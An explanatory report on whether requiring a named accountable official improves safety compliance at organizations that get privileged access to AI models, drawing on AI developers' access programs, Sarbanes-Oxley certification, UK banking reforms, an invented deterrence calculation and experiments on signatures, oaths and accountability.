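# Does naming an accountable official improve safety compliance at organizations that use AI?

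## What naming an accountable official means, and which AI programs require it

An accountable official is a named person whom an organization makes answerable for compliance with a set of safety duties. The practice was used elsewhere before AI. Under US law, chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts, and a laboratory that holds certain dangerous pathogens must name a Responsible Official to ensure that it follows the regulations. In 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, looked for something similar in organizations that wanted to use its most capable biology model. It is unclear whether such a requirement makes an organization behave more safely or only adds paperwork, and most of the evidence comes from the accounting and laboratory rules.

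A drug company that wants an AI model to help design a medicine may find that the publicly sold models refuse. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in August 2026 that its publicly available Fable models would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development, because the answers could also help someone do harm. So the company applies for a version that refuses less. The application names one employee, such as the head of research security, as accountable for how staff use the model. She may have done that job for years, or she may only learn that she was named a week later, from a colleague in the legal department. Will the company's chemists handle the model more carefully because the application names her?

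### Naming, authority, signature and liability

The word "accountable" can refer to any of four things that can happen to the head of research security. Most disagreements about whether accountability works are between people who mean different things by the word.

Designation means naming the official. By itself, it ensures that people can later find out who was responsible, and that she knows they will ask her. Authority is the power to act on what she finds by removing a user, halting a project, or stopping the company from submitting an application she thinks is wrong. Personal certification is a statement, signed in her own name, that a report is accurate or that the company has met a duty. Personal liability means that she herself could lose something, such as money, her career or her freedom, if the statement was false or the company neglected the duty.

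Any of these can exist without the others. An IT administrator can switch the model off for the whole company even if nobody has described that administrator as accountable for anything. A lawyer can sign the application and have no further contact with the model or its users. The head of research security can hold the title while a vice president overrules every request she makes to end a user's access.

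Some of the older evidence comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A chief executive who certifies accounts under the Act already runs the company, signs personally, and can be prosecuted for a knowingly false statement. Even if this improved American companies' accounts, it would not show that naming an official in an AI developer's paperwork has any effect by itself.

### How an organization gets privileged access

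Privileged AI access is access to a model that is more capable, or has fewer restrictions, than what the public gets. Sometimes only the restrictions differ. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is available only to people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted. The capabilities that Fable's stricter safeguards block are valuable to drug companies. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to 12 chosen targets, an early step in making many medicines, and sent the designs to two outside organizations for testing. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15%.

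OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind for biology and drug discovery, and its early customers included Amgen and Moderna, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). For customers who prefer the general models, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers "a less restricted version of our services". OpenAI reviews a range of governance and safety indicators before granting access.

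Developers vet organizations and grant this access on stated terms through trusted-access programs. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a guide to the company's cybersecurity program, describes the steps most clearly. An organization fills in an intake form about itself and its planned work. Persona, an identity-verification firm, then emails the contact on the form and checks the business. OpenAI separately reviews whether the organization is eligible and suitable, and decides which level of access to grant. The controls are off by default, so nothing changes for staff until an owner of the customer's account turns them on for particular users or projects. The customer may then use the models only for its own internal security work.

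OpenAI's biology and cybersecurity contracts both let it suspend or end a customer's access at its sole discretion, without a refund, or demand more documents before access continues. Losing access is the main sanction, and it falls on the organization.

Different people can handle the steps for getting access to GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says the applicant must have authority to represent the organization but does not have to be an administrator of its account. A verified owner or administrator separately accepts the terms, acknowledges the price and authorizes activation. A workspace owner then decides which employees see the model. If a drug company also names an official who answers for safety, four people may be involved, and the official is the only one without a step to perform.

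The accountable official can be far removed from the people using the AI. At Washington University in St. Louis, the central IT department gives researchers access to GPT-Rosalind in a dedicated workspace, along with guidance on responsible use, according to WashU IT's announcement. Whoever is accountable for safety there has to oversee work in laboratories that the IT department does not run. The arrangement is simpler for a single US university lab that applies through OpenAI's academic plan. One person, either the professor who leads the lab or a designated lab lead, submits the application and controls who gets access, although OpenAI's help page doesn't describe that person as accountable for safety.

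### What OpenAI has asked for

While GPT-Rosalind was in preview, from April to September 2026, OpenAI judged applicants on whether their research was beneficial, their governance was strong and they controlled access tightly. Under governance, OpenAI's *Request access* form listed processes for reporting misconduct, controls against insider risk, and "A designated individual accountable for safety and oversight". The form included nothing about how senior this individual should be, what they should be able to do, or what would happen if they did the job badly. Whoever submitted the form had to click "I certify" to confirm that its contents were accurate to the best of their knowledge, and then pass an identity check with a government ID. The submitter did not have to be the designated individual.

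The form listed what OpenAI looked for, which is weaker than a contractual requirement. OpenAI did make a named lead a contractual requirement for a different product. Organizations that want to use its general models for biological research agree to an addendum in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. By ticking a box, the customer promises as a term of the contract that it has misconduct policies, basic insider-risk controls such as periodic reviews of who has access, and "a named functional lead". The lead must watch for and respond to insider threats, and "proactively" monitor and oversee the organization's access to the program. The customer must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected or actual unauthorized access, any misuse, and any violation of the terms.

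This describes an accountable official more fully than the preview form did. The promise lasts as long as the customer takes part, so a company that leaves the post vacant is in breach. A company whose lead never looks at how staff use the model is arguably in breach too, and OpenAI could end its access.

But the addendum binds only the company, not the lead. The company warrants that it has a lead, and it must give the notice within 24 hours even if the lead is unaware of the problem. If a third party brings a claim against OpenAI because somebody used the company's credentials in violation of the terms, the company must pay, unless it is a government body legally barred from agreeing to do so. The lead does not sign anything, and the addendum does not give the lead power to remove a user or stop a project, or require the company to tell OpenAI who the lead is. Under the four-part distinction,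 this is designation with a job description, and any authority the lead has must come from the employer.

The person who submits the form declares, in the first person, that the information is accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge "after due inquiry and reasonable diligence", that they have authority to sign, and that they will write to OpenAI immediately if anything in the form stops being true. This resembles personal certification, but the signatory vouches for the content of the application, not the company's later conduct. Someone who lied on purpose might be liable under ordinary fraud law, but OpenAI's terms add no personal penalty.

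Unlike the biology addendum, OpenAI's terms for cybersecurity customers did not require a named lead in August 2026, before the program took the name Daybreak. The customer had to warrant that its application was true, keep to authorized defensive work, and accept responsibility for everything that anyone did with its approved credentials. It also had to report suspected misuse immediately, whereas the biology addendum allows 24 hours. The signatory made the same declarations as in biology. The cyber terms were financially harsher, because they stated explicitly that the usual limits on a customer's liability did not apply, and the biology addendum has no such statement.

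OpenAI's two contracts cover similar kinds of customers, but one requires a named lead, while the cyber terms instead impose a larger potential financial liability. Neither contract gives a reason for the difference. If OpenAI considered a named lead essential to safe access, it would probably require one in both. The absence of this requirement from the cyber terms suggests that the company treats a named lead as one control among several.

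### Whether the terms have changed

Both programs have since changed. GPT-Rosalind left preview on September 11, 2026, and eligible organizations worldwide can now apply for access. OpenAI has divided access into a Research tier for frontier biological work and a Discovery tier for everyday tasks, with different safeguards on each. The company's help page explains who may apply, who accepts the terms and how to limit the model to approved users, but it doesn't mention a person accountable for safety. This is weak evidence that the requirement has been dropped, because it could easily remain in the application or in the terms that an owner accepts at the end.

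The cyber program is similar. In *Request Daybreak Access*, OpenAI asks applicants to submit an accurate application and be willing to answer further questions, but acknowledges that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". During the review, OpenAI may ask about an organization's security capabilities, intended work and workspace. The published conditions for the higher tier, Daybreak Red, are mostly technical. Customers must enforce single sign-on, and those who use the most capable cyber model through OpenAI's API must also, by default, restrict access to a list of approved network addresses.

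The closest thing to an accountable official in the Daybreak guides is their advice to name, before starting, the person who will run the first workflow and the person who will review it. These roles cover only one task, but naming them may be more useful than giving someone a title, because both people know exactly what they are supposed to do and when. However, this is advice, not a requirement, and it doesn't show whether OpenAI rewrote the legal terms when it renamed the program.

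### What Anthropic, Google and the US government ask

Anthropic asks for names in some cases but not others. For Defense Access, the lowest of the three tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an organization attests to security controls such as multi-factor authentication and replacing access keys at least every seven days, but it doesn't name a safety official. For Red Team Access, which covers authorized attacks on an organization's own systems, an in-house team gives its name, its lead and its approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems authorizes each test in advance. Unlike OpenAI's functional lead requirement, this confirmation requires a decision by someone with authority each time but doesn't identify that person.

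Anthropic comes closest to personal certification when a customer wants to do security work for its own clients. Its guide requires the customer to provide a security contact and identify by name and job title "the company officer who signs off". An earlier version of the guide, from October 2026, also had applicants who wanted to run such a service confirm six security commitments in their submission. A senior person whom Anthropic can identify therefore vouches for specific commitments. The guide mentions no consequence for the officer if those commitments are not kept. It does say that an organization can be removed from the program for serving clients without approval, but that consequence again falls on the organization.

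A less visible difference may matter more. Anthropic requires an owner or administrator of the customer's account to submit the application, so the person who asks for access can also take it away from users. OpenAI's biology addendum doesn't guarantee that its lead can do this. Anthropic also has some conditions that don't depend on an official. A workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements, and an organization that exceeds its user limit (75 for Red Team Access, 25 for the highest tier) loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

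The closest comparison with GPT-Rosalind would be in biology, where Anthropic has enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program that it developed with the US government. Anthropic's announcements of the program do not mention a named safety official.

Google's role in these arrangements is to host Claude. A customer that uses Claude through Google's Agent Platform first links its cloud project in Anthropic's verification portal, then applies to Anthropic as other customers do. After approval, it accepts an Advanced AI Safety Addendum in Google's model catalogue and turns on data sharing with Anthropic. Someone with administrative rights over the project must complete those steps. They apply to Anthropic's models and don't show what Google requires of customers who want fewer restrictions on its own Gemini models.

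The US government and Anthropic also jointly review every application for the highest cyber tier, which is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. The government has its own trusted partner program under Executive Order 14409. As of October 2026 it had not published the program's framework, so it was unclear whether partners would have to name an accountable official.

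### What would count as better compliance

A year after the drug company appoints its lead, someone checking whether the appointment worked could look at paperwork, daily controls, or harm avoided, and could easily get a different answer from each.

Paperwork is the part of compliance that a reader can check from documents. These show whether the company has the misconduct policy it warranted that it had, whether the post of lead is filled, whether the company corrected its application when its plans changed, and whether its notices reached OpenAI within 24 hours. A named official can probably improve all of this fairly quickly, since much of it depends on remembering to do it, which is the official's job.

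Daily controls are the safeguards staff follow in their routine work, beyond the paperwork. They include promptly removing an employee's access when that person moves to another project, reading the usage logs, and keeping chemists from sharing a login to save time. To find out whether a company does these things, an outsider needs inspections, technical records or candid staff. An attestation from the company is a poor substitute for any of them.

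Naming an accountable official is meant to reduce harm, so that fewer people use the model to make something dangerous and fewer intruders or disloyal employees get hold of it. That reduction is nearly impossible to measure at a single organization. Serious misuse is rare, people who succeed at it have every reason to hide it, and there is no record of a theft that was prevented because a lead asked an awkward question.

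A good result on one layer does not guarantee a good result on the next. A company can tick the box for a functional lead and change nothing else, which improves its paperwork but not its controls. If the new lead starts reading the logs, the company will probably send OpenAI more notices of suspected misuse than before, and more than a careless competitor that sends none. This improvement can look like a decline, because a rise in reports may come from more misuse or better detection, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

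The developer's software also enforces some controls itself. When Anthropic makes access keys expire after seven days, the keys get replaced whether or not the customer has an accountable official, so the official shouldn't get credit for it. An official's effect would show up in controls that software handles badly, such as periodic access reviews. The system might list forty people who have access to the model, but someone who knows the work has to decide that six of them no longer need it, and must have the authority to remove their access.

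## Three views: it works, it is mostly paperwork, or it depends on what surrounds it

Suppose the drug company's head of research security reviews the list of forty people who can use the model and finds that six no longer need it. People who think naming an official works expect her to remove the six, because she would have to explain any misuse through their accounts. Sceptics expect her to write "access reviewed" in a file and leave the accounts open. A third group says the outcome depends on whether she can remove users without permission, whether anyone will check, and what she would lose if something went wrong.

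Most of the arguments for these three views come from two older disputes. One was about American company accounts after the energy trader Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. The other was about British banks after the 2008 financial crisis.

### Why a name might be enough

When several people share a responsibility, each can easily leave it to the others. At the drug company, the IT department may assume that laboratory heads check who still needs the model, while the laboratory heads assume that IT does. Both assumptions are reasonable, but together they leave the six accounts open for years.

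*Changing banking for good* (2013), the report of the UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, describes something similar at the top of British banks. Senior bankers escaped blame by saying that they hadn't known about a problem or that a committee had made the decision. Regulators could rarely get past this defence to act against individuals. The commission concluded that unless responsibility rests with an individual, nobody is held responsible.

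It wanted each bank to assign every key activity and risk to a specific senior person, who would formally accept responsibility for it. She could delegate the work, and a board could still make decisions collectively, but she would remain responsible. The Bank of England agreed that delegation "must not dilute the responsibility of the most senior individuals". Before leaving the post, she would have to write a handover certificate telling her successor how she had done the job and which problems were still open. Otherwise a problem could go unaddressed while each official blamed the other.

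Having to sign a report might also make an executive ask questions about it. In June 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, was worried that senior executives paid too little attention to their companies' reports. Its *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) proposed that the chief executive and the finance chief each certify that they had read the report, that it was true in all important respects as far as they knew, and that it left out nothing important that they knew about. The SEC expected this to make them "review more carefully" and take a larger part in preparing the reports.

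The proposed certificate covered only what the executive knew, and the SEC said that executives would not have to investigate matters unknown to them. But it also said that a critical reading would necessarily include asking about anything they did not understand. If this works, much of the benefit comes before the chief executive reads anything, because staff who expect her to ask about a strange figure will look into it first.

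The chief executive of a large company can't check the financial accounts personally, so she has a good reason to make the people who can check them sign first. Emory University, though not a listed company, adopted a version of this practice after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Its president and an executive vice president were to sign for the university, and the executives responsible for its hospital system were to sign for the hospitals. The head of research security could similarly ask each laboratory head to sign a list of the staff who still need the model. That would put the question about the six accounts to the people who can answer it.

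A named official also gives outsiders someone to call. If an AI developer sees an unusual series of requests from the drug company on a Saturday night, it needs to reach someone who can find out whether a chemist is really working late. OpenAI's biology addendum lets the lead stay anonymous, which reduces this benefit.

Finally, the official has something to lose, although supporters disagree about how much this matters. The SEC relied more on making executives pay attention than on making them afraid. It said its certificate would not create an unacceptable risk of extra liability, because the executives who signed could already be liable for misleading reports. The UK commission wanted fines, bans from the industry and a new crime of reckless misconduct. In a passage that the Church Times quoted, it wrote that the threat of prison would "give pause for thought" to senior bankers.

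These are different theories of why naming an official works. If signing itself makes people pay attention, even a simple online form could help, but if they pay attention because they fear punishment, the form will do little unless someone is prepared to punish them.

### Why it might produce only paperwork

In 1980 the SEC began requiring a company's top executives and most of its directors to sign the annual report, because it expected people who had to sign to pay more attention. In 2002 it proposed another signature because it was worried that executives were not paying enough attention. Supporters can reply that the new certificate went further. Executives had to state that they had read the report, and chief executives also had to sign for quarterly reports, which the earlier rules had not required. But the SEC itself asked the public whether certification would "have the desired effect",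 given that the same executives were already responsible for what their companies disclosed.

Romano (2005), in *Quack Corporate Governance*, turned this doubt into an argument against making certification compulsory. Romano, a Yale law professor, reviewed the research on the main corporate governance rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and concluded that it did not support them. Section 302 of the Act requires the chief executive and finance chief to certify the company's reports, take responsibility for its internal controls, and evaluate those controls. They must also tell the board's audit committee about weaknesses in the controls and about fraud by anyone with a significant role in them. Romano pointed out that these officers already had to sign the annual report and were already liable for inadequate controls and for knowingly filing a fraudulent report, so the new certificate added less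 than it appeared to.

It also had costs. Romano cited a survey in which the cost of being a public company doubled after the Act, although that figure covers much more than certification. She also cited research showing that companies responded to the Act by cutting chief executives' incentive pay and raising their fixed salaries, which compensated them for the extra risk. If so, shareholders were paying to offset some of the pressure the law had put on executives.

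Romano cited two early studies of share prices on the benefits of certification, but they disagreed about whether investors learned anything new from it. She proposed making certification optional. Banks, whose accounts are hard for outsiders to understand, might find a special certificate worth the cost, while other companies could keep the ordinary signature. Investors might also learn more from an optional certificate than from a compulsory one, because a company that expected to regret signing could decline.

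Romano's argument is narrower than her title suggests. She wrote in a footnote that neither study tested whether certification would change executives' behaviour and reduce misconduct, and that only research over a longer period could do so. In 2005 she had good grounds for saying that nobody had shown certification to be worth its cost, but not for saying that it had failed. Romano's point about existing liability also applies much better to a chief executive than to the head of research security. The head of research security had no duty to an AI developer before her employer applied for access, so naming her changes more, at least formally.

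Other critics were less careful. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called for repealing the Act, arguing that the SEC could already require certification and prosecutors could already charge executives with fraud. Larry Ribstein, a law professor who co-wrote a book against the Act, asked "Does it even have benefits?" in an interview with Cone (2006), *Larry Ribstein on the Holes in SOX*. He saw no reason to think there would be much more fraud without it.

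A simpler version of the sceptical case is that honest companies were already complying, while someone willing to falsify accounts will also sign a false certificate. In the summer of 2002, before the Act's certificates came in, the SEC ordered the largest US companies to swear to their accounts. According to Griffin (2003), 631 of the 695 companies with a deadline of August 14 met it. *Law Requiring CEO Certification of Financial Statements is the Work of Idiots* (2002), an opinion piece in Capitalism Magazine, mocked the exercise because it had produced no significant surprises. People had feared that AOL Time Warner would reveal something terrible, but it admitted to an error of only $49 million.

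But both sides would expect this. Executives may have signed without checking, or they may have checked and found the accounts mostly fine.

Some people will sign a certification without reading it. Posner, in *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications*, described an SEC complaint about a company that had allegedly filed wildly inaccurate accounts along with forged auditors' reports. The SEC alleged that the chief executive had signed both the filing and the certificate without reading either. The certificate gave the SEC an additional charge to bring, but the need to sign it doesn't seem to have made the chief executive read the filing.

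This argument applies much more strongly to fraud than to neglect. If the six accounts at the drug company are still open, it is probably because everyone is busy, and a signature could plausibly change what a busy, honest person does. So the value of naming an official depends partly on whether a developer is more worried about customers lying or forgetting.

Honest people can also produce empty compliance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. According to a summary of her early work in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination but did not clearly define it, so employers had to decide for themselves what compliance meant. They wrote policies, opened equal-opportunity offices and set up grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers spread from one employer to the next.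 In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) argued that courts then came to accept such structures as evidence of compliance, even where they did little to reduce discrimination. She called this symbolic compliance.

*Let's Talk* (2019), a review essay on Edelman's book, applied the idea to financial regulation. It identified three conditions that make symbolic compliance more likely: an ambiguous rule, no clear measure of results, and intermediaries, such as lawyers, who interpret the rule for others. A safety lead at an AI customer could easily face all three. OpenAI's addendum requires the lead to monitor access "proactively", which could mean reading logs every day or checking a dashboard once a quarter. Serious misuse is too rare to show which leads are doing well. The customer's lawyers will probably help write the application. If Edelman's account applies, customers will soon have similar leads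 with similar job descriptions, and developers will treat these appointments as a sign of safety without knowing whether anyone reads the logs.

In *Form over Substance*, published the year the Act passed, Fairfax (2002) likewise warned that the executive certification requirement "may only be symbolic".

Compliance paperwork takes time even when it doesn't improve safety. Cunningham (2025) told a US House committee that, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies may design their internal controls to be easy to audit instead of effective. He was mainly criticizing the Act's rules on internal controls, but a named official is also tempted to put what is easy to audit first. For example, the head of research security could spend an hour writing a memo to prove that she considered the six accounts, when she could have used that hour to call the laboratory heads and close the accounts. Zito (2020),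 in *SOX302 Certifications*, wrote that senior managers universally revile the certificates and the internal control report, especially at smaller companies. This is weak evidence that the requirements don't work, because managers would also hate effective ones.

The last objection is that the official becomes a scapegoat. The UK commission proposed that, after regulators had successfully acted against a bank, the senior people responsible could personally face action unless they showed that they had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013), a law firm's commentary, questioned whether this reversal of the burden of proof was compatible with the presumption of innocence when criminal proceedings were also under way.

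The problem goes beyond criminal law. A company that chooses whom to name has an incentive to choose someone it is willing to lose. If a chemist misuses the model, the company can fire the head of research security and tell the developer that it has dealt with the matter, while the vice president who refused her request to remove the chemist keeps his job. Naming her may also make her colleagues less careful, because they come to think of safety as her job.

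The commission responded by including only people who really ran the bank. That is a good solution for chief executives and board members, but it doesn't help a mid-level lead whose seniority the developer never specified.

### What has to surround the name

The UK was already naming and vetting important bankers when its banks failed and taxpayers had to rescue them, at a peak of £133 billion in cash. Under the Approved Persons Regime, regulators had to approve people before they took up certain posts. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards later found that this had created "a largely illusory impression of regulatory control". The regime mostly screened people before they started, without properly defining what each person was responsible for, and regulators rarely punished anyone senior.

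The commission, which made the best-known argument for putting one person in charge, did not think naming someone was enough. It wanted formal responsibilities to match "the realities of power and influence within a bank", because it had found that some executives who best understood a bank's risks could not reach the board or lacked the status to speak up. It therefore recommended giving the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit direct access to the board and more protection for their independence. It wanted supervisors to understand each bank well enough to act quickly, and to use their own judgement instead of working through checklists. It also wanted banks to defer much more of senior people's pay, some of it for up to ten years, so that they could cancel it if a problem emerged later.

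People who hold the third view think that naming an official matters only when it comes with authority, information, inspection and penalties. If the head of research security lacks only authority, she knows about the six accounts but can't close them. If she lacks only information, she could close them but has never seen the list. If nobody inspects, outsiders can't tell her apart from a lead who never opens the logs. If there are no penalties, an inspector can find the open accounts and nothing will happen to her.

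The disagreement with the first view is about how these parts combine. If each part adds a little safety, naming an official helps somewhat even when the rest is missing, and a developer can start with the name and add the rest later. If the parts multiply each other's effect, one missing part can leave the others with almost no benefit.

The third view is hard to prove wrong. Whenever a named official fails to prevent an accident, someone can say that she lacked authority or that the inspections were too weak. To make the view testable, its supporters have to specify in advance how much authority an official needs and how strong the inspections must be.

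The other problem is that any improvement might come entirely from the surrounding measures. A developer that inspects its customers and suspends the careless ones may get all the compliance it wants without a named official. The usual reply is that a penalty on a company is weaker by the time it reaches the person who could have prevented the problem. If the drug company loses access to the model, the chemists suffer most, and the manager who ignored the open accounts may hardly notice.

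### A deterrence example with invented figures

A small calculation shows why inspection and authority might matter so much. All the figures in it are invented.

Suppose the drug company has a 4% chance each year of a serious breach, and the official can cut this to 1% by taking care. If a breach happens, someone outside the company has a 25% chance of detecting it, in which case the official personally loses $2 million in fines and future earnings. Without care, her expected loss is 4% × 25% × $2 million, or $20,000 a year. With care it is $5,000, so taking care saves her an expected $15,000 a year.

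Now suppose better inspections raise the chance of detection to 80%. Her expected loss is $64,000 without care and $16,000 with it, so care is worth $48,000.

Taking care also has drawbacks for her, such as long evenings with the logs and arguments with chemists who want to keep their access. If avoiding these is worth $40,000 a year to her, she will take care when the chance of detection is 80% but not when it is 25%, even though her name is on the application in both cases.

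In general, she takes care when

(p₀ − p₁) × d × L > c

where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a breach without and with care, d is the chance of detection, L is her personal loss and c is what care costs her. With the figures above, detection has to exceed about 67%. If it stays at 25%, her loss has to exceed about $5.3 million.

Two changes to the example make the result less comfortable for anyone who thinks that tougher inspections are enough.

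| Invented case | Expected loss without care | Expected loss with care | Value of care to the official |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% detection | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 80% detection | $64,000 | $16,000 | $48,000 |
| 80% detection, but managers overrule her, so care cuts the risk only to 3% | $64,000 | $48,000 | $16,000 |
| 25% detection, but her own checks expose every breach | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |

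When managers can overrule the official, taking care is no longer worth $40,000 to her, because she still has much to fear but little power to prevent it. Even if detection were certain, taking care would be worth only $20,000 to her.

The last row matters for AI programs because the official is often the person best placed to discover misuse. If she reads the logs and the company reports what she finds, breaches become rarer but every one is discovered. With these figures, the two effects cancel out exactly, so she gains nothing by looking. Penalizing every breach that comes to light can therefore discourage the checks that a developer wants.

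One solution is not to penalize an official who took reasonable steps, as the UK commission proposed. A careful official would then expect no penalty, so taking care would save her an expected $20,000 at 25% detection and $64,000 at 80%. But if she could persuade the regulator that she took reasonable steps with a file that costs her $5,000 of effort, she would get the same protection for an eighth of the cost of real care, and the company would be no safer. Unless inspectors can tell a careful official from one with a good file, the rule will produce the paperwork that sceptics predict.

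Her employer can also weaken the incentive by promising to cover her losses. If it pays half, care is worth only $24,000 to her when the chance of detection is 80%. For this kind of reason, US law on foreign bribery bars companies from paying their officers' fines.

The model leaves out much of what makes people careful. The head of research security may take pride in her work and close the six accounts because leaving them open would embarrass her. She may care about her reputation among colleagues who will never see an inspection report. She may also fear a public scandal or prosecution much more than the odds justify, and the UK commission was partly counting on this when it recommended a criminal offence. Any of these motives could make her take care even when the model predicts that she won't. But fear can also lead her to block legitimate research, or make the best candidate refuse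 the job. The model is better for comparing two sets of rules than for predicting what a particular official will do.

### Where the views disagree

If a developer asks only for a name and a click, the requirement is worth having only if signing, or expecting to have to explain themselves, changes how people behave when there is no serious threat of punishment. Psychologists have tested both in experiments. A clear effect would support the view that naming an official works. If there is no effect, this minimal requirement probably produces only paperwork.

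If Romano was right that the certificate added little to existing duties, it should have had little effect on company accounts after 2002, whereas if the SEC was right, it should have made them more accurate. It is difficult to tell which happened, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act introduced many other rules at about the same time, and any improvement could have come from the auditors and internal controls instead of the certificate.

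Another question is whether naming an official works if nobody is punished. The deterrence example suggests that a penalty nobody expects to face will change very little. Supporters of naming can answer that clear responsibilities change how managers work even if regulators rarely act. In surveys, UK managers have described what changed for them under the Senior Managers regime, but their accounts of their own conduct are weaker evidence than an inspector's observations.

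A chief executive may also be a poor model for a safety official, because company accounts come out on a known date, while a laboratory accident can happen at any time, in a room the official seldom visits. The Responsible Official at a pathogen laboratory is a closer comparison, and the question there is whether having one prevents accidents or mainly improves the records.

Even good results from laboratories might not carry over to AI. A laboratory official can count vials and look inside a freezer, but someone who oversees an AI model may see only a list of users and some logs, in which a dangerous request can look much like a routine chemistry question.

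## Whether signing or being answerable changes what a person does

The best-known evidence that a signature can make people more honest turned out to include fabricated data.

### Signing at the top of the form

People usually sign a tax return after they have filled it in. In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported in the journal PNAS that people were more honest if they signed at the top instead. They argued that signing first brought ethics to mind before people had a chance to cheat.

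The paper described two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants. People did a paid task, then reported their own earnings and travel expenses on a tax form. They didn't know that the researchers could tell how much of the task they had really completed. Fewer cheated when they signed a declaration at the top of the form that the return was correct to the best of their knowledge.

A third experiment covered 13,488 customers of a car insurer, who reported their odometer mileage. Drivers have a reason to understate it, because insurers tend to charge more for cars that are driven more. Collins recounts in *A default of disbelief* that customers who signed at the top reported 2,427.8 more miles per car, an increase of 10.25%. Shu and her colleagues took the higher figure as a sign of honesty.

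By 2020 the finding had been cited 345 times, and governments had worked to put it into practice. But when three researchers, including one from the 2012 paper, tried to build on it, they couldn't find the effect in five studies. All the original authors then joined them to repeat the first laboratory experiment. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The original experiment had about 30 people in each group, while the repeat had 1,235 people in two groups, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect one-seventh as large. Signing first made no significant difference to how many people cheated, how much they cheated, or what expenses they claimed. Across all six new studies, with 5,794 participants, there was no sign that signing first reduced dishonesty.

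Kristal and colleagues also re-examined the insurance experiment. Before it began, the cars in one group had travelled over 15,000 miles further on average than those in the other. That gap was six times the supposed effect, and random assignment should have made the groups nearly equal. The team posted the original data online, and in 2021 other researchers found strong evidence that someone had fabricated it. PNAS retracted the 2012 paper on September 13, 2021, according to a public note by Mazar (2023), one of its authors.

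A developer shouldn't expect any benefit from moving "I certify" to the top of its form. Signing itself may still help, because the six studies mainly compared signing first with signing last, and there is much less evidence on whether signing is better than not signing. Two experiments found no difference between signing at the bottom and not signing at all, but one of them came from the retracted paper. An unpublished experiment by the original team found less cheating when people signed first than when they saw no declaration. Kristal and colleagues thought this was too little evidence to support a conclusion either way.

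Most of the new studies also had no penalty for lying, whereas someone who lies on a real tax return risks punishment. The studies are therefore a reasonable guide to the effect of a click on a web form, but a poor guide to the effect of a sworn statement by a chief executive, who can go to prison for lying.

### Promising to be honest

Unlike a declaration, an oath comes before the act and is a promise about what the person will do. Businesses already use oaths. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) gives the Dutch Banker's Oath as an example.

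Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test, published in Nature Human Behaviour as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. They had 44 expert researchers propose and select 21 oaths, then recruited 21,506 people in the UK and the US to play an online game in which players could make more money by evading tax. Some players took one of the oaths before playing, and others took none.

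Zickfeld and colleagues reported that ten of the 21 oaths significantly improved tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because only about one in 21 would have passed the usual statistical test by chance if no oath had worked. The experiment was also large, averaging nearly a thousand people per group. Two of its 30 authors had also worked on the retracted paper, but this experiment tested a different idea on new participants.

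The other 11 oaths made no significant difference, so the wording matters. Zickfeld and colleagues found little evidence that the oaths worked better for some kinds of people than for others. They also asked experts and laypeople to predict which oaths would work best, and both groups failed, although the experts came closer. A developer whose lawyers draft a solemn promise for customers therefore has no good way to know whether it will work without testing it.

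For the head of research security, this is mildly encouraging, because it shows that words alone can change what some people do, even without a threat. But the players could make money by lying, and they played soon after taking the oath. Her job lasts all year, and she is more likely to fail at it because she is busy than because she is tempted. An oath might make her more truthful when she tells the developer that she has reviewed the forty users, but it is less likely to help her remember to do the review in March.

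OpenAI's biology addendum would probably not produce even this benefit, because the functional lead, whose later conduct matters most, doesn't promise anything.

### Expecting to explain yourself

There is more research on whether people take more care when they expect to be questioned. In psychology, accountability means expecting that you may have to justify your beliefs, feelings or actions to someone else. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a systematic review, covered 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016.

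In the best-known review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) found that being answerable makes people's judgment less biased in some conditions, has no effect in others, and makes the bias worse in others. Tetlock was blunter in an interview with Government Executive (2017), saying that most forms of accountability "do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice".

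For accountability to help, according to Tetlock, people must expect to answer to an audience they respect, must not know what that audience thinks, and must not feel pressure to defend something they have already said or done. He called this "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience".

The reasoning behind these conditions is that people avoid mental effort when they can. If someone knows what her audience wants to hear, the easiest thing is to say it. If she has already made a decision, she will look for arguments in its favour. But if she hasn't decided and can't guess what the audience thinks, she has to imagine the objections a critic might raise, and she may notice that one of them is right.

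The head of research security's situation meets these conditions poorly. She knows the developer wants to hear that she reviews access and has found no problems. If the developer contacts her only after something has gone wrong, she will be defending decisions she made months ago. She would probably think harder if she knew, before starting her review, that a respected biosecurity specialist would pick five of the forty users and ask why each one needed the model. She couldn't prepare a standard answer, because she wouldn't know which five the specialist would pick, or whether the specialist would think her too strict or too lax.

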